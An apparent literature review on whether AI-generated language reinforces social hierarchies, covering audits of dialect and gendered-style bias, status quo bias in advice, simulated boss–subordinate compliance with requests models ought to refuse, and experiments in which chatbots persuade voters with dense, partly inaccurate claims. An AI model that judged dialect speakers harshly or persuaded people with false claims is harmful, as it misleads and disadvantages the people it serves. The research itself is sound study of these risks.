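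Symbolic power is Bourdieu's term for power that lasts only as long as people, including those near the bottom, take a social ranking for granted. Nobody has to intend it. Someone with an assured accent can leave another person tongue-tied just by being present.

A hospital porter asks a chatbot to check a message to a manager that begins "We was two short on Friday". The chatbot replies, "Here's a more professional version," and changes "was" to "were". The manager would have understood the original, though the advice may well be prudent. But the chatbot's wording implies that the porter's usual way of speaking is unprofessional, and a porter who was taught the same thing at school is unlikely to object.

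Bourdieu adds that words alone can't create belief in their legitimacy. Schools and employers sustain that belief because they award qualifications and jobs. A chatbot can award neither, so on this theory it should be better at maintaining an existing hierarchy than at starting a new one. Its influence would grow if schools and employers copied its wording into their forms and marking guides.

### The standard variety as apparent neutrality

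Linguists regard all varieties of a language as equally capable of expression, but many people believe that some are inherently better. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) call this belief "standard language ideology". They point out that the standard variety is an abstraction that no real community speaks. People can define it only by contrast with the speech of marginalised groups, and in the United States it draws on the habits of middle-class white men.

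Standard language ideology is effective because the standard variety doesn't seem like a variety. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes how people see it as neutral, intelligible everywhere and right for every occasion. Suppose a woman in Lagos writes to a chatbot in Nigerian English about a wedding invitation, and it answers in standard American English. She may not notice that the reply is in a particular variety, whereas users would notice if the chatbot answered everyone in broad Glaswegian.

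Language models probably favour the standard variety of a language even before anyone rates their replies. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) traces this to mass schooling, which taught millions of people to write alike and so produced enough uniform text for a statistical model to learn from. Ugwuanyi adds that companies then tell raters to reward correctness and consistency, which can lead raters to mark down their own variety of English.

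Complaints about AI writing can also reinforce social hierarchies. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that an email he had received used the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. People from Nigeria and elsewhere replied that they had learned such words at school. An article in the Guardian suggested that African workers had passed the word on to ChatGPT while training it, and called the resemblance between African English and machine prose "the final indignity".

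Ugwuanyi searched a large collection of online news for "delve into". The phrase appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023. It was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. These results weaken the Guardian's claim but don't refute it, because the claim concerned business English, which a collection of news can't test directly. Either way, a formal English word had become grounds for suspicion, which most affected people who had learned their English from books.

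Ugwuanyi also discusses what the linguist Christian Mair calls a "standardisation paradox". Models may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms, but they may also spread other Englishes because they learn from varied text and from raters in many countries.

### Claims that a sentence leaves unstated

American Scientist's *The Manipulative Side of Chatbots and AI* (2025) warns that chatbots can produce the same implicit communication that politicians and marketers use to manipulate listeners. Linguists distinguish several ways a sentence can convey more than it states.

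A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. If a chatbot tells a job applicant, "Correcting your grammar will help employers see your strengths," it presupposes that the grammar is wrong. Linguists test for presuppositions by turning the sentence into a question or a denial. "Will correcting my grammar help?" and "Correcting your grammar won't help" both still presuppose that there is something to correct. But African American English has consistent rules of its own, and an applicant who writes in it may be following them correctly.

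An implicature, a term from the philosopher Paul Grice, is something a listener infers from the speaker's choice of what to say. If a manager asks a chatbot to compare two candidates for team leader and reads, "Daniel thinks strategically. Maria is punctual and well liked," the manager will probably infer that Maria doesn't think strategically, because a helpful writer would have said so if she did. The chatbot could cancel the implicature without contradicting itself by adding that Maria also thinks strategically. Grice explained implicature in terms of what speakers mean to convey. A chatbot may not mean anything, but the manager is likely to draw the same conclusion anyway.

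Framing means describing a situation so that some aspects stand out, as in the surgeon's choice between survival and death rates. A chatbot could describe a district with "The area is improving, and rents have risen by 30%" or with "Rents have risen by 30%, and many older tenants have had to leave." Both may be true, but the first describes the district from the newcomers' point of view.

A reader who wants to object to an implicit claim in a reply first has to notice the claim and put it into words. But people could hardly talk without implicit claims, and many are unobjectionable. "My sister is late" presupposes that the speaker has a sister, for example. An implicit claim matters for social hierarchy only if it ranks people.

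### Applying the theory to language models

Smith and colleagues sort the problems into five kinds. Models default to the standard variety, serve speakers of other varieties worse, caricature those varieties when imitating them, make it easy for outsiders to borrow them, and sometimes suppress them altogether. Smith and colleagues separate what researchers have documented in models from the likely effects on society, such as speakers coming to think less of their own variety. They infer many of these effects from older research on schools, housing and employment, so half of their account is prediction.

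*Developing Critical AI Language Literacy* (Schneider and Oliveira, 2025, *AI & Society*) uses prompting experiments on bias linked to race and language to understand models as cultural artefacts. *Racio-Linguistic Biases in Large Language Models* (Schneider, 2024), presented at a conference, appears to describe the same project. For a master's seminar, ten people entered six prompts into ChatGPT in languages from English to Tamil and in varieties such as the Berlin dialect. The replies depended on the language, the phrasing, the sensitivity of the topic and what each person had asked before. Because those histories differed, the seminar couldn't easily tell whether a difference between replies came from the language or the user. The exercise seems better suited to teaching people to look for bias than to measuring it.

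Other researchers apply similar ideas to whole languages. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) links the dominance of English, in training text and elsewhere, to what Bourdieu called symbolic violence, in which a dominant group imposes its standards on others by cultural means. Schneider and Migge, in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*, draw parallels between colonial ideas about language and those in AI development. These comparisons help explain where a bias might come from, but they can't establish how large it is or how it affects people.

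Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, offer a theory that is easier to test. They separate the generation of wording from its selection, uptake and persistence. AI-generated wording changes a community's language only if people adopt it and keep using it, however much text models produce. Researchers also need a baseline estimate of how the language would have changed without AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos find that existing evidence mostly concerns the frequency of particular words, which does not show a change in meaning, let alone in anyone's status.

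### Four links that evidence can test

Their theory concerns language, but a social hierarchy also depends on how people treat each other. AI-generated language therefore strengthens hierarchies only if the text treats groups unequally, people adopt its wording or views, they treat each other differently as a result, and the effect accumulates across a society. To see how each condition could hold or fail, suppose managers at many companies draft performance reviews with the same chatbot.

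Researchers can test the chatbot for unequal treatment by giving it identical notes about Daniel and Maria. If its reviews consistently praise his judgement and her manner, and the pattern holds across many other names and versions of the notes, the chatbot is treating them unequally. The test doesn't support that conclusion if there is no gap, or if the gap comes and goes with small changes in phrasing. Even a consistent gap strengthens the hierarchy only if the chatbot's reviews are more slanted than those the managers would have written themselves. If the managers are more biased, using the chatbot could help Maria.

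To test uptake, researchers could randomly give some managers slanted drafts of reviews and others balanced ones. If the managers given slanted drafts submit more slanted reviews, that would support the second link. The support would be stronger if they later used the same phrases in reviews they wrote alone. If they edit the slant out, the second link fails. Liapis and Panagopoulos note that once people adopt a model's phrases, others give those phrases the trust they give the person using them. They call this "provenance laundering".

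A slanted review may not affect an employee's promotion, because the committee might look only at sales figures. To test the third link, from review to promotion, researchers could randomly assign committees to read a slanted or a balanced review of the same employee. A lower promotion rate after the slanted review would support the link. Equal rates would count against it if the study was large enough to detect a meaningful difference.

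The fourth link is the hardest to test. It would gain support if the promotion gap between men and women widened more at companies that adopted the chatbot than at similar companies that didn't, and stayed wider for years. Evidence that the gap followed its earlier trend, or that committees learned to discount the chatbot's phrases, would count against it. Neither result would be conclusive without random assignment, since a company might also change its promotion rules when it adopts the chatbot.

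A large bias in text can have a small effect on decisions. If a chatbot slants 200 of 1,000 reviews of women, managers leave the slant in 100 of them, and five of those women miss a promotion because of it, then a bias in 20% of the reviews has changed 0.5% of the outcomes.

Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that small effects can also build up. Suppose that each year the phrases a chatbot uses most replace 5% of the older phrases still in use, which never return. After ten years, about 40% of the older phrases would be gone (1 − 0.95^10). This assumes that the chatbot's most common phrases stay the same, although companies keep releasing new models. Using one model everywhere could do more harm, because Maria might face the same slant at every employer, whereas individual managers differ in their prejudices.

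### Bias without a manipulator

Even if all four links held, they wouldn't prove manipulation. Most definitions of manipulation require intent, and the chatbot may slant Maria's review because its training text contains the same pattern. The indifference account doesn't require intent, but it concerns how a system chooses its words, not whether those words favour one group.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) defines manipulation from the target's side, counting behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. On this account, Othello's rage would still be manipulated if Iago were a machine, or if Desdemona really had been unfaithful. If a bad dream had convinced Othello of her infidelity instead, the result would be just as tragic, but his behaviour wouldn't count as manipulated because nobody would have wronged him.

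A committee that passes over Maria because of a slanted review might therefore be acting on a manipulated belief, even though nobody meant to mislead it. But the account has to define "the relevant way" narrowly enough to avoid counting nearly every effect of injustice as manipulation. For example, a woman who walks to work because discrimination has kept her wages low is also acting because of an injustice, but it would be odd to call her walk manipulated. The review is unfair to Maria whether or not it manipulates the committee, so criticising it doesn't require this account.

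### The levelling argument

AI-generated language might instead weaken hierarchies. If the legitimate style gives people an advantage partly because few can write it, a tool that writes it for anyone should reduce that advantage. A hospital porter can now send a message as polished as a surgeon's. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe this kind of writing help as a "technology of access". They cite a study by Liang and colleagues of consumer complaints to a US federal agency, in which estimated AI use settled at a modestly higher level in areas where people had less education. This is consistent with people using AI to make up for a disadvantage. However, use was also higher in highly urbanised areas, and we can't tell from figures for whole areas which residents used it.

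Bourdieu's theory suggests that any levelling would be temporary. Words stop setting people apart once everyone uses them, and people with high status then move on to something rarer. Bourdieu describes intellectuals who adopted a relaxed, hesitant way of speaking that distinguished them from people striving to be correct. Something similar may have happened to "delve", which became much less common in research abstracts after commentators publicised it as a mark of ChatGPT. If polished prose becomes a sign of machine help, confident writers can leave their prose a little rough, while the porter may still need to sound polished.

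This reply seems stronger where readers apply a fixed standard than where writers compete, because the levelling is more likely to last. A bank's complaints office only has to decide whether each complaint is clear and valid, so one customer's good letter doesn't weaken another's. An employer ranking 200 applicants, however, is looking for something that sets one apart, so a style they all share helps none of them much.

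Another, older argument for a common standard is that it helps strangers understand each other and gives people access to education and public services. Smith and colleagues reply that these benefits have never reached everyone equally and that the standard has often brought stigma to speakers of other varieties. They suggest that models could translate between varieties instead of moving everyone to a single one. But a chatbot that automatically imitated each user's variety might produce a caricature, and they conclude that no single default is correct.

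Researchers could test the levelling argument by randomly offering writing help to job applicants who speak different varieties of a language, then comparing the gaps in interview offers with and without it. The results would support the argument if the help narrowed the gap and the gap stayed narrow as the tools spread. A reopened gap would count against it, as would evidence that employers suspect AI more readily in applications from some groups than from others. One person who replied to Graham expected professors to show that kind of suspicion, assuming that ChatGPT had written a foreign student's essay because it contained "delve".

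## Audits of generated text: whom the language favours

Unequal treatment in the text itself is the easiest to test of the four links between AI-generated text and social hierarchy, because researchers can send a model the same request thousands of times, changing only one detail. These audits have found consistent differences in treatment by dialect, small differences for a writing style more common among women, and a marked preference for existing policies.

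### One request, written two ways

An audit starts with a trait that arguably should not affect the answer. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether chatbots write equally good professional documents for people with different writing styles. Linguists have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with more of these features and once with fewer.

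In one pair of prompts for the same email, the direct version is "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" and the collective version is "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". The direct prompt produced a draft that goes straight to evaluating progress, discussing challenges and setting goals. The collective prompt produced a friendly offer of help, followed by a draft that opens "I hope this email finds you well".

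One pair proves very little, because a model's word choice is partly random and the same request might produce a different reply the next time. The researchers therefore scored every reply on measures such as average word length and the school grade a reader would need to understand it. They then tested whether the average difference within pairs was bigger than chance would produce. Comparing within pairs matters because a job application is usually harder to read than an email, whoever asks for it.

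The last step is to look for other explanations. The two requests above differ in more than style, since one says "review" and the other "appraisal", and only the second invites the model to work with the user. Such differences could also affect the output, so an audit is less reliable when its inputs are poorly matched.

Even a well-matched audit can show only that a model writes differently for two people. Researchers need an experiment with readers to find out whether they think less of one person's email.

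### Plainer replies to a style more common among women

Van Koevering and Field tested GPT-4 and three smaller open models. Requests in the woman-associated style generally received replies that were easier to read and used shorter words, though not every measure differed for every model. GPT-4's replies were also less formal.

These gaps are small. In a follow-up test, GPT-4's emails were written at about a grade 9.6 level for the woman-associated requests and grade 9.9 for the others, a difference of about a third of a school year. For job applications, the figures were about 13.3 and 13.7. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but word counts differed reliably only for GPT-4's emails. Politeness and assertiveness didn't differ.

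To check whether the models were simply copying the user's style, the researchers tested how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of the reply. It explained at most 34% of the variation on any measure, and usually far less. Simple copying is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but subtler kinds remain possible. For example, an invitation to write "together" tends to produce a chatty opening before the draft. If the scores cover the whole reply, part of the gap comes from this opening, which the user would delete before sending.

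The researchers also added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each request, and the name had virtually no effect. They suggest that models may use writing style as a stand-in for gender. But if a model guessed the user's gender and then followed a stereotype, a name should have changed its replies too. It seems more likely that the models respond to the style itself. If so, anyone who writes in that style would get plainer drafts more often, including men, and women would still get more of them if they use the style more.

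Names seem to matter when a model chooses between people. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) cites a University of Washington study of résumé screening by three language models. The models selected men's and women's names at equal rates in only 37% of the study's 27 tests.

The gap between real men and women is probably smaller than a third of a grade, because the rewritten requests exaggerate the style. The woman-associated email requests contained nine hedges on average, and the man-associated ones about three. One woman-associated request asks for a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble" and then for a second version "if it's okay with you". Raters scored the woman-associated requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the man-associated ones 4.33, about the same as real requests. The models may therefore have reacted partly to odd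 prompts.

It is also unclear whether a plainer email is worse. Many style guides would recommend it, and someone who writes "maybe we could" may want a warmer message than someone who writes "compose". Field told the magazine Human Resources Director that she worries colleagues will judge the sender by it. The study has only weak evidence on this. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and judged which author seemed more competent. It chose the document from the man-associated request 25 times and the other 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie. Van Koevering told the magazine that the AI chose the man-associated version "most of the time", which is true only if the ties are excluded.

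Small changes in wording can affect readers in other settings. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study that combined an audit with a test on people. Chatbot summaries of product reviews were more positive than the originals, and customers who read a summary were 32% more likely to buy. Researchers would need to show the emails to colleagues to learn whether a difference of a third of a school grade has a comparable effect.

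### Dialect

The best-known dialect audit is reported in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They adapted a method from the study of speech, in which volunteers hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' characters. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and examined which words the models predicted were likely to describe the writer. When told to match writers with jobs and to sentence imaginary murderers on the basis of a short statement, the models gave writers of African American English less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often.

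When the prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, the same models described them fairly positively. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the training had taught models to hide the prejudice without removing it. This is plausible because raters can mark down an openly racist reply but seldom see a bias that appears only across many replies.

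Training might add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarises work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, the programs that predict which replies raters will prefer. These programs often gave lower scores to text in African American English, so a chatbot trained to maximise their scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

Later models show much the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. The average gap was 0.77 for professional tone, 0.31 for whether the writer seemed hireable and 0.18 for intelligence. Three models didn't rate the writers as less intelligent.

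In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard version written by crowd workers. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When a model saw one tweet at a time, most gaps between the ratings of the two versions were small to moderate. The gap for articulateness was one of the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations in favour of the standard version, while the gap for determination was close to zero.

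The gaps generally grew when the model was given both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. This matters for hiring, where a manager might ask a chatbot to rank a shortlist. An employer who tested the chatbot on one application at a time could conclude that it was nearly fair. However, other versions of Meta's Llama model didn't consistently show the increase.

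Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which dialect it was reading often made the bias worse, particularly in side-by-side comparisons. This conflicts with the idea that training has at least dealt with open prejudice. Both may still be true, because naming a dialect is different from naming a race, and raters may have had little reason to correct prejudice about dialects.

In all these audits, it is hard to match texts so that they differ only in dialect. For example, "Imma stay in my room" differs from "I'm going to stay in my room" in both dialect and how casually it is spelled. A model that rates anyone's casual writing as less professional would therefore seem prejudiced against African American English. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a third version in casually spelled standard English. Casual spelling is a much weaker justification for a harsher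 criminal sentence than for a lower rating on professional tone.

Some audits have found little or no bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between software engineering and a janitor's job for writers of each dialect. When told to reason step by step first, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, chose software engineering for everyone. But its overall bias scores differed somewhat between the dialects, and the same instruction made Llama 3.2 more biased. Equal treatment on one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat the dialects equally on other questions, or that other models will.

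Most of these tests ask a model to judge people, which chatbots seldom do openly in ordinary conversation. The results matter most where organisations use models to sort applicants or moderate posts. For everyday writing help, a more relevant test would check what a model does with a sentence someone began in African American English.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which variety of English six open models favour when continuing a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across 17,479 real tweets and their translations, all six leaned towards standard English even when the preceding words were in African American English. The preference was strongest for grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". It could arise without any hostile stereotype, because standard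 English is far more common in training text. But a user writing in African American English who accepts the suggestion ends up with a sentence that shifts into standard English.

Van Koevering and Field object when a user's style affects the reply, whereas *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects when it doesn't. Both can be right, because the tasks differ. Someone who asks for help finishing a personal message probably wants it to sound like them, while someone who asks for a job application wants it to impress an employer. Van Koevering and Field propose that models should write for a document's audience, which would suit the job application. But if the employer dislikes African American English, this means giving in to the prejudice.

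### Whose voice survives rewriting

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to polish it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined how this affects differences between writers, using seven datasets with over 880,000 texts.

The study's best-known result comes from a small part of that collection. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning barely changed, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance between a text and the average shrank by 11–29%. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3's grammar corrections of the abstracts, which raised the variance, though not by a statistically significant amount.

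The researchers used most of the other texts to check whether the same thing has happened outside the laboratory. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity became less varied in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts, though in the abstracts the decline had begun years earlier. On Reddit and in the abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variety, but they found no such relationship in the news articles. These results are consistent with homogenisation, the loss of variety as many people use the same models, but changes in who posts and why could produce a similar trend.

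Sourati and colleagues tested whose traits disappear when a chatbot rewrites their text. They used texts by people whose age, gender, politics and personality they knew, and trained classifiers, simple programs that sort text into categories, to predict these traits from the original writing. They then ran the same classifiers on versions that a chatbot had rewritten. Accuracy fell for every trait, and for age it fell almost to the level of random guessing.

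The errors after rewriting also skewed towards particular groups. The classifiers more often labelled authors as older, male and Democratic. They also more often labelled them as having strong moral concerns, as agreeable and open to new experience, and as low in empathy and extraversion. So rewriting amplified features typical of those groups and suppressed features typical of younger people, women, Republicans, and empathic or outgoing writers. The shifts were large for politics and age but small for gender and empathy.

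The shift towards sounding like older men matches a familiar social hierarchy, but it's hard to see how sounding like an agreeable Democrat raises anyone's status across American society. The gender and party results also come from only 710 texts, apparently from Congress, where people rarely write as informally as they would to a friend.

A classifier's guess about a writer's gender may differ from a reader's impression. If men in the original texts wrote more formally, any rewrite that adds formality would push the guesses towards "male", although a human reader might notice only that the text was tidy. Rewriting also weakened the link between gender and words for negative emotions, which women had used more often, but it left the link between gender and social words intact.

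Losing these signals could help some writers. As Sourati and colleagues acknowledge, the cues that let a psychologist detect depression also let others discriminate or spy. A woman applying to a prejudiced employer might benefit if her letter no longer sounded like a woman's, though she would get a fair hearing only by sounding like someone else. This possible benefit fits the argument that AI writing help levels hierarchies.

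These results could be consistent with Van Koevering and Field's, even though one study finds that models make everybody's writing look more male and the other finds that they respond to a woman-associated style with less formal text. A chatbot could make a woman's email more formal than her own draft but still less formal than the one it writes for a male colleague. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the sizes of their effects may not apply to current chatbots.

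### Advice that favours what already exists

Chatbots also influence people through advice, which can be biased without mentioning a social group. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots' advice favours existing arrangements over new ones.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot says no. In a matching prompt with the same trade-off, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The chatbot says to keep it.

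The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100%, presenting the plan once as new and once as existing. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 replies in total. On average, the chatbots supported an existing plan about 70% of the time and a new one about 34% of the time. The six chatbots behaved alike, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

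Chatbots showed no strong sign of this bias in advice on recipes or home heating. For cars, they were about four times as likely to suggest an electric model to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a rule takes time and money, and somebody probably weighed up the rule before adopting it. But these considerations probably don't justify a gap of 36 percentage points, particularly when the prompts don't mention them.

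Part of the gap could also come from how the questions are worded. A chatbot that tends to answer "no" will oppose both introducing the turbine pause and repealing it, even if it has no bias towards the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study of moral dilemmas in which models showed a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people didn't share. Wynes and colleagues used two phrasings of each scenario, which may have reduced this problem, depending on how the phrasings differed.

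In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models changed their advice on risky choices when the same odds were presented as losses instead of gains, much as patients respond differently to survival rates and death rates. The change was larger than the variation between repeated answers to one prompt, and it persisted when the researchers replaced their fixed templates with conversational wording. Status quo bias may therefore be one example of models' general sensitivity to wording. It could still do harm, because people who ask about an existing policy will naturally describe it as existing.

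The study in PsyPost suggests that chatbots might resist change more than the people they advise would, which is what matters for social hierarchy. People generally prefer inaction to action in moral dilemmas, and the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A council that consulted a chatbot about a new policy might therefore be slower to act than one that didn't.

A preference for existing policies tends to favour whoever benefits from current arrangements, but it can also protect disadvantaged groups. Text from a chatbot with this bias would oppose a new equal-pay rule but support the same rule once it had passed. The bias's overall effect depends on which policies a society already has.

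Users may find the bias hard to spot because the chatbot can argue either way. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models wrote persuasively for whichever side of a question the user assigned, regardless of the position the models usually took. When the user asked for advice on a real decision, the models followed the user's stated preference less and were just as opinionated. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new, which should work fairly well if models can argue for either side on request.

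### When advice depends on who asks

Advice can also vary with users' circumstances. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway than to users in Canada. This is sensible up to a point, since Norwegians already buy many more of them. But in both countries the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people bought them.

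Salary advice is harder to audit. Suppose Daniel and Maria have the same job, experience and city, and each asks a chatbot what salary to request. It tells Daniel to ask for $92,000 and Maria to ask for $85,000. Maria is almost certainly worse off. The figures might accurately predict what employers would offer each of them, but if Maria follows the advice, her lower request helps make the prediction come true. An auditor who compares the advice only with current salaries would find nothing wrong with it, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether Maria's advice should match what women are currently paid or the advice given to Daniel.

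### Simulated bosses and subordinates

Researchers have also tested whether models reproduce hierarchies when they play people of different rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, assigned models to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One character made a request from a list of things a model ought to refuse, and another model judged whether the second character complied.

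All six models in the main test complied more often with requests from higher-status speakers (7.4% to 11.5%) than with requests from lower-status ones (5.2% to 8.1%). Higher-status characters also changed the other character's mind more often. With GPT-5, for example, they succeeded in 18.2% of conversations, compared with 15.7% for lower-status characters.

The gaps are only a few percentage points, and they tended to shrink in larger models. Mistral 24B, one of the larger models, complied slightly more often with the lower-status speaker (2.4% versus 2.2%). When the researchers told GPT-5 not to show the effect, it refused nearly every request from either speaker. Some of the requests were hardly dangerous, such as one for a dirty joke.

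Each conversation paired a superior with a subordinate, so the design changed both ranks at once. A model playing a teacher might obey because the principal has authority or because it plays teachers as more compliant with everyone. Comparing these conversations with ones between characters of equal rank could separate the two explanations.

Status may also matter less than ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) paired a stronger model with a weaker one. The weaker model deferred in 78% of trials regardless of the status it was given, while the stronger model deferred in only 37% when it had the higher status.

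These simulations suggest that models have learned from human writing that people tend to obey their superiors. They don't show that chatbots defer to real users of higher status. To test that, researchers could send a chatbot the same requests, with the user introduced as a hospital's chief surgeon in some and as a porter there in others, and compare how often it complies.

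## Experiments on open persuasion by chatbots

To find out whether people believe what a chatbot writes, which audits can't show, researchers have a chatbot argue openly for a position and measure how far people's opinions change. In most of these experiments, people's stated views move by several points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive chatbots tend to be those that make the most factual claims, and whether the claims are true seems to matter less.

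### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 UK adults, probably the largest sample in this field. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across 707 issues, the average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

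Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computing power associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But a company's later tuning can matter more than size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they are probably the same size.

The researchers also trained a program to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the researchers sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the most expensive model to persuade people.

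The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Of the eight that the researchers tried, the most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on political persuasion did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

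Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation its information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes in training and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to increase the density of their replies. Density is therefore a plausible cause of the added persuasion, but the experiments never varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

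Conversations with more factual claims were often less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all 466,769 claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers think the errors are a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When they told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

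The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, tuning and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### Does it help to know the listener?

There is little evidence for the common expectation that AI would persuade by fitting its arguments to each person's profile. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving models information about participants. The most elaborate combined participants' stated attitudes with nine facts about their background and politics. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

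Earlier results were similar. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 user data to tailor political messages. The tailored messages persuaded people, but not measurably better than untailored ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from either tailoring or conversation. Their result on conversation conflicts with the much larger experiments in the UK.

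A chatbot adapts to its listener even without a profile. If a woman says that a car ban would strand her disabled father, the next reply can deal with disabled access, even if the chatbot doesn't know her age or party. The conversational experiments therefore suggest that a profile adds little to what people reveal as they talk. They don't show what a company could do with years of someone's private messages, because none of them used such data.

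### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a single policy may be easier to change than a preference for president. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

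*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. The average effect on American participants was smaller, about 2 to 3 points. The Star (2025) reported that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author, said that about one respondent in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention.

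Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this with political advertising, which a realistic estimate suggests shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because viewers can ignore an advertisement, while these participants had agreed to a conversation. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

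The American effect may have been small because voters already knew what they thought of Trump. A further experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. Voters there were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, a question on which few people can have had long-settled views, and conversations moved opinion by more than 10 points.

Facts again mattered, as supplying them was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies that the researchers identified in the chatbots' messages. The chatbots had instructions to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. A voter who asked chatbots on both sides for their best case would have received equally polite answers with evidence of unequal quality.

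### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

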